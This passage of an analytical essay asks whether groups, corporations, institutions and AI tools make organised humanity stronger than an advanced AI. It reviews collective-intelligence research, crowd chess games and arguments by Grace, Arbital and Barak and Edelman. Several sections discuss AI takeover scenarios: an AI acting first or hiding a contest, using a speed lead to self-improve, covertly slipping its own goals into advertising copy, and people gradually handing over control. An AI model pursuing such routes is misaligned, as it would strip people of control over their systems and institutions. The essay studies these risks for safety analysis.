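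In Kate Gordon's 1924 study, participants estimated the weight of an object. The averages were more accurate than the individual estimates, and larger groups did better, which fits the averaging formula. In a 2015 study by Roger McHaney and colleagues, groups whose members had worked together before were better at detecting lies than newly formed groups. Earlier research had found that new groups were no better than individuals. Laboratory studies of strangers may therefore underestimate what an established team can do.

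Beating the average member is also a low standard. Psychologists call it weak synergy when a group does better than its average member, and strong synergy when it does better than its best. According to *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, groups often struggle to achieve either. AI agents seem to have a similar problem. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) tested teams of them on three exercises from human psychology, including one about surviving on the Moon and one about being lost at sea. The teams consistently matched or beat their members' average but failed to match their best member. In the lost-at-sea exercise, the gap persisted even when the experimenters told the team which agents were experts on which items.

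*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010), the best-known modern study, compares groups with other groups. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a general intelligence factor, *g*. Woolley and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups and named it *c*. Their two studies involved 699 people. In the first, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and planning a shopping trip, and then played checkers against a computer. One factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores, and the next for only 18%. A group's *c* score correlated with its performance at checkers at 0.52. The correlations for its members' average and highest intelligence were only 0.18 and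 0.13, and neither was statistically significant.

The second study gave 152 groups of two to five people an architectural design task. Among people who did the task alone, intelligence correlated with performance at 0.33. When groups did it, *c* predicted the results but the members' average intelligence did not. Across both studies, *c* was higher in groups whose members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and lower in groups where a few people dominated the conversation.

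If this is right, an organisation can become more capable by changing how its members work together, without finding cleverer people. But other researchers have had trouble reproducing the factor, *c*. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, found 14 studies covering 19 separate samples. Woolley or close collaborators had helped study 12 of these samples, and all of their attempts to reproduce the factor succeeded, while all the independent attempts partly or completely failed. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect the main correlations reliably. Across eight samples and 857 groups, *c* had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on later tasks, explaining about 7% of the variation. The correlation for average individual intelligence was 0.06, but this came from only five samples, and earlier meta-analyses of group performance had put it at 0.28.

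Critics disagree about what the group tests measure. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-analysed six samples and concluded that no general factor explained much of the variation across tasks. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) reviews other failures to find such a factor, including a study by Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis that found no dominant factor in groups who communicated by text. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that the members' own intelligence accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) tested 85 students in 29 groups and found two factors. They resemble acquired knowledge and reasoning about new problems, the two parts into which some psychologists divide individual intelligence.

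Woolley's side has more data. A 2021 analysis by Christoph Riedl and others pooled 22 of the team's own studies, with 1,356 groups, and again found a single factor, which explained 44% of the variation. Rowe, Hattie and Munro object that it left out the independent studies, most of which had reached different conclusions. Woolley has since helped to revise the single-factor account. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) also analysed 22 studies with 1,356 groups, and found strong support for a hierarchy of three factors, which it identifies as collective memory, attention and reasoning.

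This dispute has limited bearing on a comparison with AI, because a *c* score ranks one small group against another and doesn't measure how far either would outperform a person. The groups also had at most six members, who typically worked together for an hour or two. Their results are a poor basis for conclusions about a ministry or an oil company, where people specialise for years and the organisation outlasts its members.

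### One champion against a crowd

Chess allows a more direct test with far more people. In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, began a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to vote. According to Microsoft (1999), which hosted it, more than 58,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Kasparov moved every 48 hours, and the voters had 24 hours to choose a reply by plurality. Four experts aged 14 to 19 each recommended moves to them. After four months and 62 moves, 51% of the voters chose to resign.

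Kasparov won narrowly. Nielsen reports in *Kasparov versus the World* that Kasparov often couldn't tell who was winning, and said he had put more energy into this game than into any other, including his world championship games. Some very strong players helped the crowd, but none was as strong as Kasparov, and its average member was far weaker. If a group playing chess at this pace could play only as well as its best member, the World should have lost more easily.

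This is probably because a day per move lets different people examine different continuations in parallel and compare results. *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) shows how this worked at the tenth move. Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion and one of the four advisers, had found a new queen move on a pocket chess set. She checked it with her trainers and posted it on the public bulletin board, and two Russian grandmasters independently endorsed it. The move narrowly won the vote, and Kasparov praised it as great.

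Both sides also had help from computers, so the result doesn't measure human ability alone. Members of the World team used the chess program Crafty and tables of solved endgames, and Kasparov had his own program, Deep Junior. Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, complain that there were no published rules of play. The core of the human effort was also tiny, with 10 to 20 regular analysts emerging on the bulletin board, while 90% to 95% of voters saw only the official experts' suggestions.

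The same account describes process losses that ended the World's chance of a draw. At move 51, an inferior move narrowly beat the one favoured in the team's discussion. Some people boasted of stuffing the ballot, and one member showed that this was possible by supplying 5% of a later vote alone. At move 58, an email to Krush arrived late, so her recommendation did not appear on the site in time, and the voters chose a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly. The World failed to act on its analysts' better judgement, just as some of Torrance's crews ignored a gunner who was right.

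A crowd did better against Magnus Carlsen in 2025. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that it forced a draw by repetition after 32 moves, with over 143,000 players casting 508,000 votes in six weeks. The game used a randomised starting arrangement, which made memorised openings much less useful. Five coaches advised the crowd. On the fifth move, 35% voted for a blunder that would have lost a piece, and the sound alternative won by only 700 votes. Chess.com, the host, had predicted in its *Announcing* post that Carlsen would "almost definitely" win. That post explains the voting but contains no rule about engines, the chess programs that now play much better than people. Chess.com tries to catch players who use engines, but a single voter could have checked a line with one and then argued for it in the discussion.

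A few months later an even bigger crowd lost to a much weaker opponent, Levy Rozman, an International Master, a title below grandmaster. TarjeiJS reports in *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game* that Rozman checkmated the World in 41 moves after 225,054 people had cast 988,000 votes. Some of them were very probably stronger than Rozman. One of the crowd's coaches said that the majority could not be talked out of capturing pieces, despite the discussion. In 2024 the former champion Viswanathan Anand had also beaten a crowd, of nearly 70,000. Across these four games, larger crowds did not visibly play better. The first crowd, in which Krush connected the analysts to the voters, was the smallest and gave the champion of its day his hardest game. Four games under different rules can't establish a law, but they suggest that organisation counted for more than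 size.

None of these crowds came close to the level of a modern engine. Carlsen's peak rating of 2882, reached in 2014, is the highest that any human has achieved, as FlowingData's *Magnus Carlsen chess match against the wisdom of crowds* (2025) notes. The strongest engines stand at around 3,600 on lists compiled from games between engines. Those lists and the human one are not on quite the same scale, but the gap is roughly 700 points. Under the usual rating formula, the weaker side's expected score per game is

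1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

which for 700 points is about 0.017. Carlsen at his peak could expect fewer than two points from a hundred games. A gap of that size also separates him from a good club player rated about 2,180. Even a crowd that always played as well as Carlsen would therefore be far behind, unless it used the engine itself, in which case the comparison is about tools.

### Whether people "stack"

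Grace's essay includes the argument that corporations pursue goals and are more capable than any single person, so reasoning that predicts disaster from advanced AI seems to predict disaster from corporations too. Nate Soares of MIRI replied on Twitter that "humans can't stack into superintelligent corps", and that if they could, people should certainly try to give those corporations good values. Whether humans can do this depends on the task, and he didn't say which tasks he had in mind.

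If "superintelligent" is used in Bostrom's collective sense, the reply is close to true by definition, since no existing organisation meets that standard. But this reading doesn't do much to answer Grace's objection, because a company can fall well short of Bostrom's definition and still be a far stronger opponent than one person.

If the reply means that groups cannot far exceed individuals, it is wrong about work that people can divide. No engineer could design a modern airliner alone in a lifetime, and AISafety.info mentions companies that design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. In this sort of work, adding people increases what a group can do almost without limit, as long as the group remains well managed.

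Soares's point holds for best-member tasks, where the result depends on the group's most able member. The expected ability of that member rises very slowly with group size, and groups often fail to follow their best member anyway. AISafety.info doubts that ten thousand average physicists working together could have invented general relativity, as Einstein did. This is plausible, though nobody could test it, but ten thousand physicists picked at random from a large enough profession would include some exceptional ones. Soares's point also holds for long chains of thought under time pressure, where Amdahl's law applies and only a faster mind helps.

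For averaged judgements, the reply is partly right. A modestly sized group is much more accurate than one person, but adding more people soon stops helping if they share the same errors.

A reader of AISafety.info's article thought that companies are one evolved way of arranging people, and that a sufficiently clever arrangement might reproduce the thinking of a deeper or even a faster mind. The Kasparov game somewhat supports the claim about depth, since a loosely organised crowd with computers played better than one would expect from its members. Speed is harder to reproduce, because every step that passes from one person to another takes at least as long as speaking or typing, however the people are arranged.

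Much therefore depends on which kind of task a struggle for control would be. Arbital argues that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee and often worse than their own chief executives. It also argues that companies lack instrumental efficiency, meaning that an outside observer can often see a better strategy than the one a company is following. Arbital gives no measurements to support this, but the laboratory work on groups and their best members makes it believable. If so, a machine only slightly better at strategy than the best human might plan better than a government with a million employees.

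Carrying out a plan is another kind of work, which includes running power stations, patching computers, guarding buildings and moving supplies, mostly in thousands of places at once. Organised people are very good at this, but a superior strategist with no workforce is not. The Microsoft-sized firm would lose at Go because each side makes one move at a time and has the same number of stones, whereas a government can act in many places at once and starts with most of the resources.

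## Accounting for shared knowledge, markets and institutions

The formulas for group performance measure what people gain by pooling their labour or guesses, or by relying on their best members. They leave out most of the advantages a modern country has over the same number of clever strangers on an empty island. The strangers could divide up work and vote on plans, but they would have no libraries, power stations, courts or market prices. Earlier generations built most of these things, and to match a civilisation, an AI would have to inherit them, replace them or manage without them.

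### The collective brain

Researchers call this build-up cumulative culture. People learn what earlier generations knew, improve it a little and pass it on, until the result is far beyond anything one person could invent. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that a society works like a brain in which people are the neurons. New ideas come mostly from luck, small improvements and combinations of older ideas. How fast they come depends on how many people are in contact, how accurately they copy one another and how much their ideas differ. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, point out that more than one person independently invented calculus, the radio and the telephone, which suggests that no single genius was essential to any of them.

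Henrich published a mathematical model in 2004 that explains why numbers should matter. Everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled member of the last one. Most of the copies are worse than the original, but occasionally a learner surpasses it, and this happens more often when there are more learners. Suppose that the most common result falls short of the original by α, that β measures how widely the results vary, and that there are *N* learners. Then

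change in average skill per generation = β(0.577 + ln N) − α

The average holds steady when *N* equals *e* to the power (α/β − 0.577), which is about 600 people if α is seven times β and about 1,700 if it is eight times β. A smaller group slowly loses the skill, while a larger one improves it. Computers can copy files exactly, so in this model α is close to zero for anything an AI system already has stored, and even a tiny population of such systems could keep it indefinitely.

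The evidence from real societies is mixed. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd counted the fishing tools of ten Pacific island groups and found 71 in Hawaii and 13 in Malekula. Ridley's *Pacific fishing technology and the catallaxy* puts the population at the time of Western contact at 275,000 in Hawaii and 1,100 in Malekula, so 250 times as many people had five to six times as many tools. Contact with other islands also seemed to matter. Yap, which was well connected, had 43 tools, while the remote Santa Cruz group had 24 with almost as many people.

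Mark Collard and colleagues had looked for the same pattern in 20 hunter-gatherer groups and not found it. Climate, which affects the risk of running out of food, predicted those groups' tools better than population did. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, then studied 40 farming and herding societies and found that population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts. Among their explanations for the difference are that hunter-gatherers may be better at sharing information, and that population may have little effect until a society exceeds roughly 12,000 people, the size of the largest hunter-gatherer group in the earlier study.

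Experiments have also given conflicting results on whether people do better when they have more people to learn from. Muthukrishna and colleagues had people learn to tie climbing knots or reproduce a picture in an image editor, with each generation learning from the one before. Some could learn from five predecessors and others from only one. By the last generation, the worst performer among those with five predecessors was better than the best performer among those with one. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, found the opposite with paper planes. Some of their 543 students built eight planes alone, and the rest built one each after studying planes by one, two or four members of the previous generation. Over eight generations, planes flew about 1.2 metres further when students had one plane to learn from, but did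 not clearly improve when they had two or four. Students working alone improved by about 1.4 metres.

The likely reason is that the students had to look at every plane, including the bad ones, whereas Muthukrishna's participants knew the scores and could choose whom to learn from. Fay and colleagues suspect that the extra planes overloaded people's memories. If so, a large population helps only when learners can find its best work. Modern societies use journals, exams and search engines to do this. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* similarly reports theoretical work in which a population's size matters less than how its members are connected.

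On a larger scale, Henrich and Muthukrishna report that patents per person in US counties doubled in the two decades after railways arrived. Trains also brought customers and investors, so contact between inventors may explain only part of the increase. None of this research measures how much stronger culture makes humanity, but it gives good reason to think that most of humanity's strength comes from accumulated knowledge and the connections between people. This raises the question of how much of that strength an AI would get.

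### How much of the stock an AI inherits

Written knowledge is the easiest part for AI to inherit, because developers train models on enormous amounts of it. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) describe the models as a new way for people to use information that others have accumulated, comparable to print, markets and bureaucracies. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. They also argue that large models are not agents. That claim holds up less well now that developers build agents out of these models, but the point about inheritance doesn't depend on it.

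AI models inherit human knowledge imperfectly. Farrell and colleagues compare a model to a compressed photograph, which keeps the overall picture but loses detail. They expect models to be most accurate about situations that are common in the training data and least accurate about rare or new ones. *What General Intelligence Requires (2026)* likewise holds that AI systems have access to human culture only "in a limited form", and adds that taking part in a culture means reinterpreting and extending what one inherits.

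Recent experiments suggest that AI systems can build some shared knowledge and institutions among themselves. In *TerraLingua (2026)*, simulated societies of AI agents wrote down norms, built institutions and reused one another's creations, but only when the environment put pressure on them and they could share what they made. Otherwise the societies collapsed or stopped accumulating anything, however capable the agents were. *GlossoGen (2026)* found that only strong models could develop a new language, but weaker models could then learn it. Similarly, people can easily acquire a hard invention once there is a working example. Simulated societies are very different from an industrial economy, though, and these results are better evidence about whether AI agents can accumulate culture than about how much they would.

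Tacit skill is know-how that people learn by practice or from an expert because nobody can put it into a manual. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite research by César Hidalgo, Ricardo Hausmann and others which found that countries cannot develop a new industry unless they already have certain related ones. A country with a good library cannot make jet engines from reading alone, and an AI that has read everything about them may be similarly limited. Grace thinks AI systems could probably acquire tacit skill much as people do, given the same opportunities. A firm already provides some of these opportunities when it lets an AI agent read its messages and listen to its engineers' repair calls.

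Other knowledge is built into equipment. Bob, the average American in Grace's comparison, can use a phone that he could never design, and an AI could likewise run a chip factory without knowing why its builders chose each setting. But it would need access to the factory, which it can't copy in seconds as it can a textbook. A factory is in a particular place and belongs to someone, so to use the most valuable equipment, an AI would need either people's permission or some way to take control without their consent.

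### Wages, rights and access

People may withhold affordances such as pay and access to equipment from AI systems. Grace points out that in a modern economy it generally makes more sense to sell one's work than to accumulate technology privately. It would be strange, for example, for a household to invent its own electronics. An AI that sold its work would pass most of its discoveries on to society and get its power from its pay, though it doesn't need pay to do what its developers trained it to do.

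Suppose a firm spends $100,000 a year to run a system that does $1 million worth of work. The firm and its customers divide the other $900,000, and the system ends the year with nothing. A human expert doing the same work could have saved money, bought shares and hired staff. As one exception, Grace allows that an AI might serve its own aims through the work itself, for example by writing advertisements that sell the product and also slightly further its goals.

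Present law fits this picture fairly well, since it lets software make contracts but not own anything. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, an "electronic agent" can make a contract that no human has reviewed. The contract binds the people or firms the software acts for. Software has no legal personality, and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from granting any to AI. However, an agent with the password to a company's account can spend the company's money without owning it.

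The main reply to Grace is that people will give AI systems access because it is profitable. One reader of the essay argued that AI systems need only be slightly better than people to take over most jobs, because any firm or country that gained an advantage from them would push its competitors to follow. Much of an agent's value also depends on access. A purchasing agent that cannot spend money, or a programming agent that must ask before changing a file, saves its employer little time. Employers can therefore hand over much practical control without anyone deciding that AI should have rights.

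People don't understand AI systems well enough to be sure what goals the systems have, and Grace points out that this makes a system less attractive to use even if it happens to be perfectly loyal. Where an AI is only a little better than people with good tools, an employer may prefer the people. This distrust will probably slow the handover of work to AI in jobs where a betrayal would be ruinous, and slow it much less in jobs where mistakes do little harm.

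Employers may also be less cautious than everyone else needs them to be, because they don't bear all of the harm. Suppose giving an agent wider access would save a firm $1 million, with a 1% chance of causing $200 million of damage, of which the firm would pay $20 million. The firm's expected loss is $200,000, so it goes ahead. The expected loss to everyone, including the firm, is $2 million, twice the saving. Grace similarly expects people to build AI systems that are somewhat more agentic than is best for society, because others suffer some of the side effects.

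The argument about wages is therefore a good one against the idea that AI systems would grow rich through honest work. It is much weaker against a gradual handover in which each step is profitable to someone. That scenario is similar to one in which people legally own the whole economy but still lose control of it. A lot then depends on whether people can withdraw access from AI systems whose work they have come to rely on.

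### Estimating well and planning well

Knowledge and equipment help people only if they judge correctly what is true and what to do about it. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines a standard for each. An agent has epistemic efficiency relative to an observer if the observer cannot predict which way its estimates will be wrong. If *x* is the true value, *x̂* is the agent's estimate and *K* is everything the observer knows, including the estimate, then

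E[x̂ − x | K] = 0

The estimate may still be far off. A superintelligence probably wouldn't know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. But if people could tell that its figure was 10% too high, it could use the same reasoning to correct the figure.

Share prices are the best human example of shared knowledge. Prices of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index sometimes move by 10% in a month, and almost nobody can reliably predict when. Anyone who could would make money by buying shares that were too cheap, and their buying would push the price up until the opportunity disappeared. Markets therefore reward people for finding pricing mistakes, and prices come to reflect what those people know without their having to explain it. This works best for heavily traded assets over short periods. Prices can also leave things out altogether. Farrell and colleagues note that the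 harm from carbon emissions may not affect prices unless a government taxes the emissions.

Instrumental efficiency applies to strategies. An agent has it relative to an observer if the observer cannot think of a strategy that would serve the agent's own aims better. In symbols, if *U* is how well a strategy can be expected to serve those aims, then

U(agent's strategy) ≥ U(s)

for every strategy *s* that the observer can come up with. A modern chess program meets this standard relative to an ordinary player. When it makes a move that looks foolish, the player should conclude that the move is better than it looks, because by thinking about the board the player has no hope of finding a better one.

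According to Arbital, no firm or other economic actor meets this standard in the world at large. A company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive or abandons a policy that many investors had long known was a mistake. The market had valued the badly run company correctly, but investors couldn't correct the mistake. Nobody can pay a stock market a hundred million dollars to design a nuclear reactor and be confident that no human could have proposed a better one. Few firms run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time. Arbital suggests this is because the answers tend to embarrass overconfident managers. Even a good prediction market can only compare plans that somebody has already thought of.

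Arbital somewhat overstates the contrast. Investors who see a company making a mistake can buy enough of it to replace the management, and sometimes do. Competition also improves strategy over time, because firms try different plans and those with bad plans go bankrupt. But a takeover is slow and expensive compared with selling a share, and firms can learn from a bankruptcy only after it happens. Learning from failures is a reasonable way to find out how to run supermarkets, but it would be a poor way to prepare for a struggle that humanity could not recover from losing.

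Organised humanity therefore looks stronger at estimating than at planning. An AI would find it hard to beat people at valuing things they trade in large quantities, and forecasting contests between AI systems and human crowds can test how far this extends to other questions. It would find it much easier to improve on the plans of a ministry or a board of directors, but that would not make it easier to match organised humanity at carrying plans out.

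An AI also doesn't need to be efficient to be dangerous. In the comments on Arbital's article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that few arguments about superintelligence depend on efficiency, and that the safety problem does not change in kind when a system becomes smarter than people in every way. A commenter conceded in reply that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs. An AI could beat a government while making some mistakes that people could see, just as a general can win a war despite blunders that historians can point out.

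### Why corporations have not taken over

Grace argues that the case for AI risk would also predict disaster from corporations, given their goals as well as their abilities. A company that cared only about revenue could do well for years before the harm became obvious. Yet few people think corporations threaten human survival. Grace suggests some possible reasons, such as that corporations consist of people, or are not smart or coherent enough. If one of these reasons keeps us safe, anyone making the case for AI risk should mention it and show that AI will be different.

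Arbital responds to that challenge by citing the limits on how well companies plan and how fast they think, as well as the motives of the people who work in them. Even tobacco companies, which have acted ruthlessly towards the public, employ people who would refuse to help kill everyone. Managers who break the law for their company, for example by having a rival's chief executive murdered, may go to prison themselves, while most of the benefit goes to others.

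Arbital also notes that a corporation faces opposition from governments, trading partners, the public and other corporations of the same size, whose people all think as fast as its own staff. An AI might escape this balance by getting ahead of its rivals. If two AI projects are two months apart and the leading system begins to think at 100 times human speed, it can do almost seventeen years of human thinking in those two months. It could use that time to improve its own algorithms, which a company cannot do with its employees' brains. This argument assumes that the leader's progress was limited by thinking time. If it needed new chips or laboratory results, most of the seventeen years would be wasted.

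Jenner and Treutlein reply more simply that corporations have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. Even two million employees are only about one in 4,000 of the world's people. A firm's staff only partly share its goals and lose much effort to poor coordination, so it cannot keep growing stronger merely by hiring. By contrast, they expect AI capabilities to scale much further. They also think economic competition could lead to very bad outcomes in the long run even without AI, but far more slowly.

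Together, these replies refute the claim that AI must be harmless because corporations have been. But they rely on AI having abilities that corporations lack, so they are less convincing for an AI that is only slightly superhuman, runs at an ordinary speed and needs people to carry out its plans. Such an AI would face many of the same obstacles as a company.

The record of corporations is also less reassuring than the argument assumes. The British East India Company ruled large parts of India with its own army for about a century, until the British state took over its powers in 1858. It grew that powerful thousands of miles from the Parliament that was supposed to supervise it, where the usual checks on companies were weak. This suggests that corporations are restrained largely by their surroundings, and that people should not count on the same restraint from AI systems in different surroundings.

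Some checks on corporations could also apply to AI. Governments can prevent any one developer from getting too far ahead of its rivals, and can make the people who deploy a system personally liable for what it does. The need for willing employees is the check that applies least well to AI. If a company's board wanted to do something monstrous, it would have to find staff to do it, and some would refuse or tell a journalist. AI agents might not refuse or report it unless their developers had trained them to. As companies replace staff with agents, this check will weaken for companies too.

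Christiano thinks that many ways of giving AI systems good goals would also work for organisations, and that a really good solution for organisations would be worth examining for AI. The history that Farrell and colleagues describe offers some guidance on how institutional checks develop. Print eventually acquired editors, peer review and libel law, and financial markets acquired deposit insurance and securities regulators. People had to work hard for these institutions, which succeeded to varying degrees and needed continual revision. They would have much less time to make such revisions for AI systems that improve within months.

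## Adding software tools to the human side

Besides institutions and inherited knowledge, people have software, and a growing share of it is AI. Until the 1960s, NASA employed people called computers to do the calculations for its missions. A $10 calculator can now do sums that no human can, yet nobody fears that calculators will take over the world. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) start from this example in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, then give the strongest form of the argument about tools. They think people facing a powerful AI will have other powerful AI on their side, so it would have to beat the people and their AI together.

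### Short-term and long-term goals

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman sort AI systems by how far ahead their goals reach. Winning a chess game, designing a cheap bridge that carries a given amount of traffic and picking shares to hold for a week are short-term goals, because someone can judge the result without waiting years. Maximising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, since nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. Taking over the world would also be a long-term goal. Short-term AI includes agents as well as non-agentic tools. A self-driving car or a trading program acts without asking anyone, but it counts as short-term if its goal is near.

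For the sake of argument, they accept that some AI will far outperform today's humans in many fields. They then say that people would lose control to it only if two hypotheses were both true:

1. There will be a powerful AI that has long-term goals.
2. In several key fields, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

Most arguments about AI risk focus on whether AI will have dangerous long-term goals. Barak and Edelman also consider whether such an AI could overpower the people of its time, who would have AI with short-term goals to help them. If this short-term AI is nearly as useful as AI with long-term goals, a country that used only short-term AI would not be at a great disadvantage.

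One illustration compares two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. Both can write software, design products and analyse markets equally well, so they differ mainly in who sets the strategy. The all-AI firm wins easily only if its strategist is much better than a person with AI advice. The comparison is useful because both firms have most of the abilities that make advanced AI sound frightening, so those abilities give neither an advantage.

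Barak and Edelman doubt that the AI strategist would have much of an advantage. An AI adviser can explain how a decision would improve something measurable, such as how selling at a loss would increase market share. An AI chief executive would be worth having only for strategies too complex to explain so briefly, like a chess program's queen sacrifice that depends on a huge tree of later moves. The board would have to follow such strategies blindly, and Barak and Edelman think sensible boards would refuse. This is plausible for a single large gamble, but boards could also come to trust an AI through a long record of success. And a human chief executive who accepted nearly all of an AI's advice would be running the firm in name only.

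Their claim that only long-term AI would have to be powerful is also probably stronger than a loss of control requires. An AI no more capable than people with good tools might still win if it acted first, started with control of something important, or hid that there was a contest, just as the leaders of a coup can succeed without being more capable than the rest of the army.

### Skill over long horizons

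The argument about strategy depends on the claim that skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as plans get longer. Barak and Edelman compare this to weather forecasting, where elaborate computer models predict the next few days far better than simple rules do but lose their advantage further out. They also cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises people not to waste effort on questions that a rule of thumb can answer or that nobody can answer.

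A standard piece of arithmetic about chaotic systems supports them. Suppose that a forecaster's initial error is *ε*, that errors double every *d* days, and that a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches *L*. The forecast then stays useful for

d × log₂(L/ε) days

If errors double every two days, a forecaster who measures everything a thousand times more precisely can predict about 20 days further ahead. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days. If business and politics behave like this, even an enormous advantage in analysis would let an AI predict only a little further ahead.

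A planner can do well without seeing far ahead. A good sailor crossing an ocean cannot know the weather on the other side, but still arrives sooner than a bad one by responding better each day. If a firm improved its position relative to its rivals by 1% a week, and the gains compounded, it would be about 13 times better off after five years, even without a five-year plan. Barak and Edelman could reply that a human-led firm's AI would suggest the same weekly improvements. That reply holds only if people act on the suggestions as quickly and as well as an AI-led firm does.

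A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy that works, while they have to show that none exists. The objection is right about what they would have to prove, but the AI would also have to recognise the strategy that works. If it could not tell that strategy from many plausible bad ones, it would be guessing, as people do.

For evidence about people, Barak and Edelman use Dal Bó and colleagues' study of the cognitive tests that Swedish men took for the army. They compare the scores of men who later worked in various elite occupations.

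| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Parliamentarians | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
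| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675,000 |

If scores follow a normal distribution, about a fifth of all Swedish men scored higher than the average head of a large company. Barak and Edelman say that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. Instead, the jobs with the longest horizons go to people who score lower than doctors, and these jobs often pay more than doctors earn. Given how much companies pay, Barak and Edelman think it unlikely that they are overlooking better candidates.

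The data show that companies and voters don't choose leaders mainly for their test scores, but they are weaker evidence about whether a higher score makes someone a better leader. Medical schools select students by examination, while a future chief executive also needs ambition, contacts and a willingness to manage people, so the two occupations would have different average scores even if intelligence helped equally in both. Among the chief executives, average scores and pay both rise with the size of the firm, as one would expect if ability mattered more in bigger jobs. Sorting occupations by planning horizon is also imprecise. Another reader pointed out that scientists follow long plans too, such as Richard Hamilton's programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture, which looked uncertain for years before Grigori Perelman completed it.

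Above all, the scores provide almost no evidence about minds far outside the human range, because the occupational averages lie within one standard deviation of each other. Similarly, a study showing that the cleverest chimpanzee rarely leads the troop would not help predict what happens when humans arrive in the forest. To extend the pattern to superhuman AI, Barak and Edelman need the argument from chaos, which doesn't depend on the Swedish data.

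### What an agent can do that a person with a tool can't

Suppose that people do have tools as capable as a rival agent. Grace lists three advantages the agent might keep:

1. An equivalent tool might not exist, for example if the training that produces an ability also produces an agent.
2. An agent knows the final goal and can fit every step to it. A tool that does one part of the job doesn't.
3. People use the abilities of their own minds more smoothly than they use a tool.

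Grace is unsure whether the first two matter much, and thinks the smoother connection matters mainly for brief, unimportant tasks. Someone good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but probably won't make better decisions about a mortgage, because there is time to find a calculator. If a step takes *t* seconds and fetching the tool adds *d* seconds, the person with the tool takes 1 + *d*/*t* times as long as someone with the ability built in. A ten-second delay makes a one-second calculation take 11 times as long, but adds only 0.3% to an hour's work.

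Grace describes a scenario in which this smoother connection is the main difference. Agents have a big advantage in fast dealings with people and in fast-changing strategic situations, while tools do most of the large, one-off tasks such as advanced science. But large tasks usually consist of small ones. If a project needs 10,000 exchanges between a person and a tool, and each wastes a minute, the person loses about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks. People can avoid this by giving the tool bigger pieces of work, but then the tool has to choose more of the steps itself.

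In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, described how an economy of tools could work. He called the idea "comprehensive AI services". Each service does a bounded job, such as translating a text, designing a component or checking a design for faults. No single system needs to be generally intelligent, because the services together can do almost anything. When a new kind of job comes up, a service that specialises in developing other services builds one for it. AI can speed up AI research in this way without any one system rewriting itself to pursue its own goals.

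A city that wanted a new railway, for example, could ask several services to propose routes and others to estimate the costs and criticise the proposals. Officials would then choose a route. Since the services come from different developers and compete, one can expose another's mistakes. This version of the tools argument explains where tools equal to an agent would come from, since the abilities an agent would need would already exist as services that anyone could buy.

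Drexler does not claim that agents are harmless or that nobody will build them. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a forum post, quotes Drexler as saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". The post adds that anyone with safe and capable AI could probably build a dangerous agent by the same methods. The industry has also so far developed rather differently from how Drexler pictured it. The leading developers train a few very general models and sell each of them for thousands of different jobs, so one service differs from another mostly in the instructions given to the model.

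### Why tools tend to become agents

Karnofsky proposed in 2011 that advanced AI could work as a tool, like Google Maps, which calculates the best route and displays it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive. Karnofsky thought this difference made tools much safer, since programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the action. But the same separation makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent, because only the last step has to change.

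Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people will keep turning tool AIs into agents. One reason is commercial. Drivers want directions only so that they can arrive, so they would prefer a car that takes them there. A person who stays in the process also limits how fast it can run, by Amdahl's law. If a human overseer takes up half the time spent on each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program could only double the overall speed. The better the AI becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the person. The overseer may not provide much safety either, since people who approve a machine's decisions all day lose the skill to question them.

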